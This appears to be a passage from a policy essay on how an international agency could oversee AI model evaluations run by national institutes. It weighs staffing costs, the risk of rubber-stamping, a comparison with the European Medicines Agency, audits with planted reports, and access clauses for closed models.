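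The agency could also build both parts at once, on different scales. Five people, costing about $1.5 million a year, could choose and assign tests from the first month while the institutes ran them. The agency could hire the other 20 over time and begin repeat tests on open models well before it had access to closed ones. Early results on closed models would go unchecked, but someone outside the institutes would at least have chosen the tests.

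### Would a small core become a rubber stamp?

A core of 25 people would depend on laboratories that knew more about each model than it did. Many of its staff would probably come from those laboratories and hope to go back. Under pressure to publish before a release, they might approve whatever results they received, and the agency's name would make a weak national test look like an international finding. That could be worse than having no core, because other governments might stop checking for themselves.

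EMA's record is mildly reassuring. In 2025 it recommended 104 medicines and rejected seven, and companies withdrew another 20 before the committee gave an opinion. About a fifth of these medicines therefore did not get a recommendation. Those figures show that EMA stands up to companies, but not how often its committee overrules the national teams, which is closer to what an AI core would have to do. EMA also gets two independent reports on most applications, while the core in the comparison would repeat only a fifth of the tests.

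*Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority* describes the European Commission as a body that "mostly rubberstamps" EMA's opinions. This is less worrying than EMA itself being a rubber stamp, because the politicians are deferring to the experts.

The core could best answer the objection by publishing each year how many results it had repeated, how many it had changed and why. If it never changed one, outsiders would not know whether the laboratories were excellent or the core was careless. An outside auditor could find out by secretly adding false reports to the core's queue. If the core really noticed four out of five discrepancies, it should catch about eight of every ten planted reports whose tests it repeated.

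This reply works well for open models, which the core can always test again. It works for closed models only if developers give the core access. If AISI or the American institute had access and the core did not, the core could read the institute's transcripts but could not be sure the institute had shared them all. Each institute's access agreement would therefore need a clause that lets the core attend a test or repeat it. If a developer refused this clause, the agency should publish the result under the institute's name alone.
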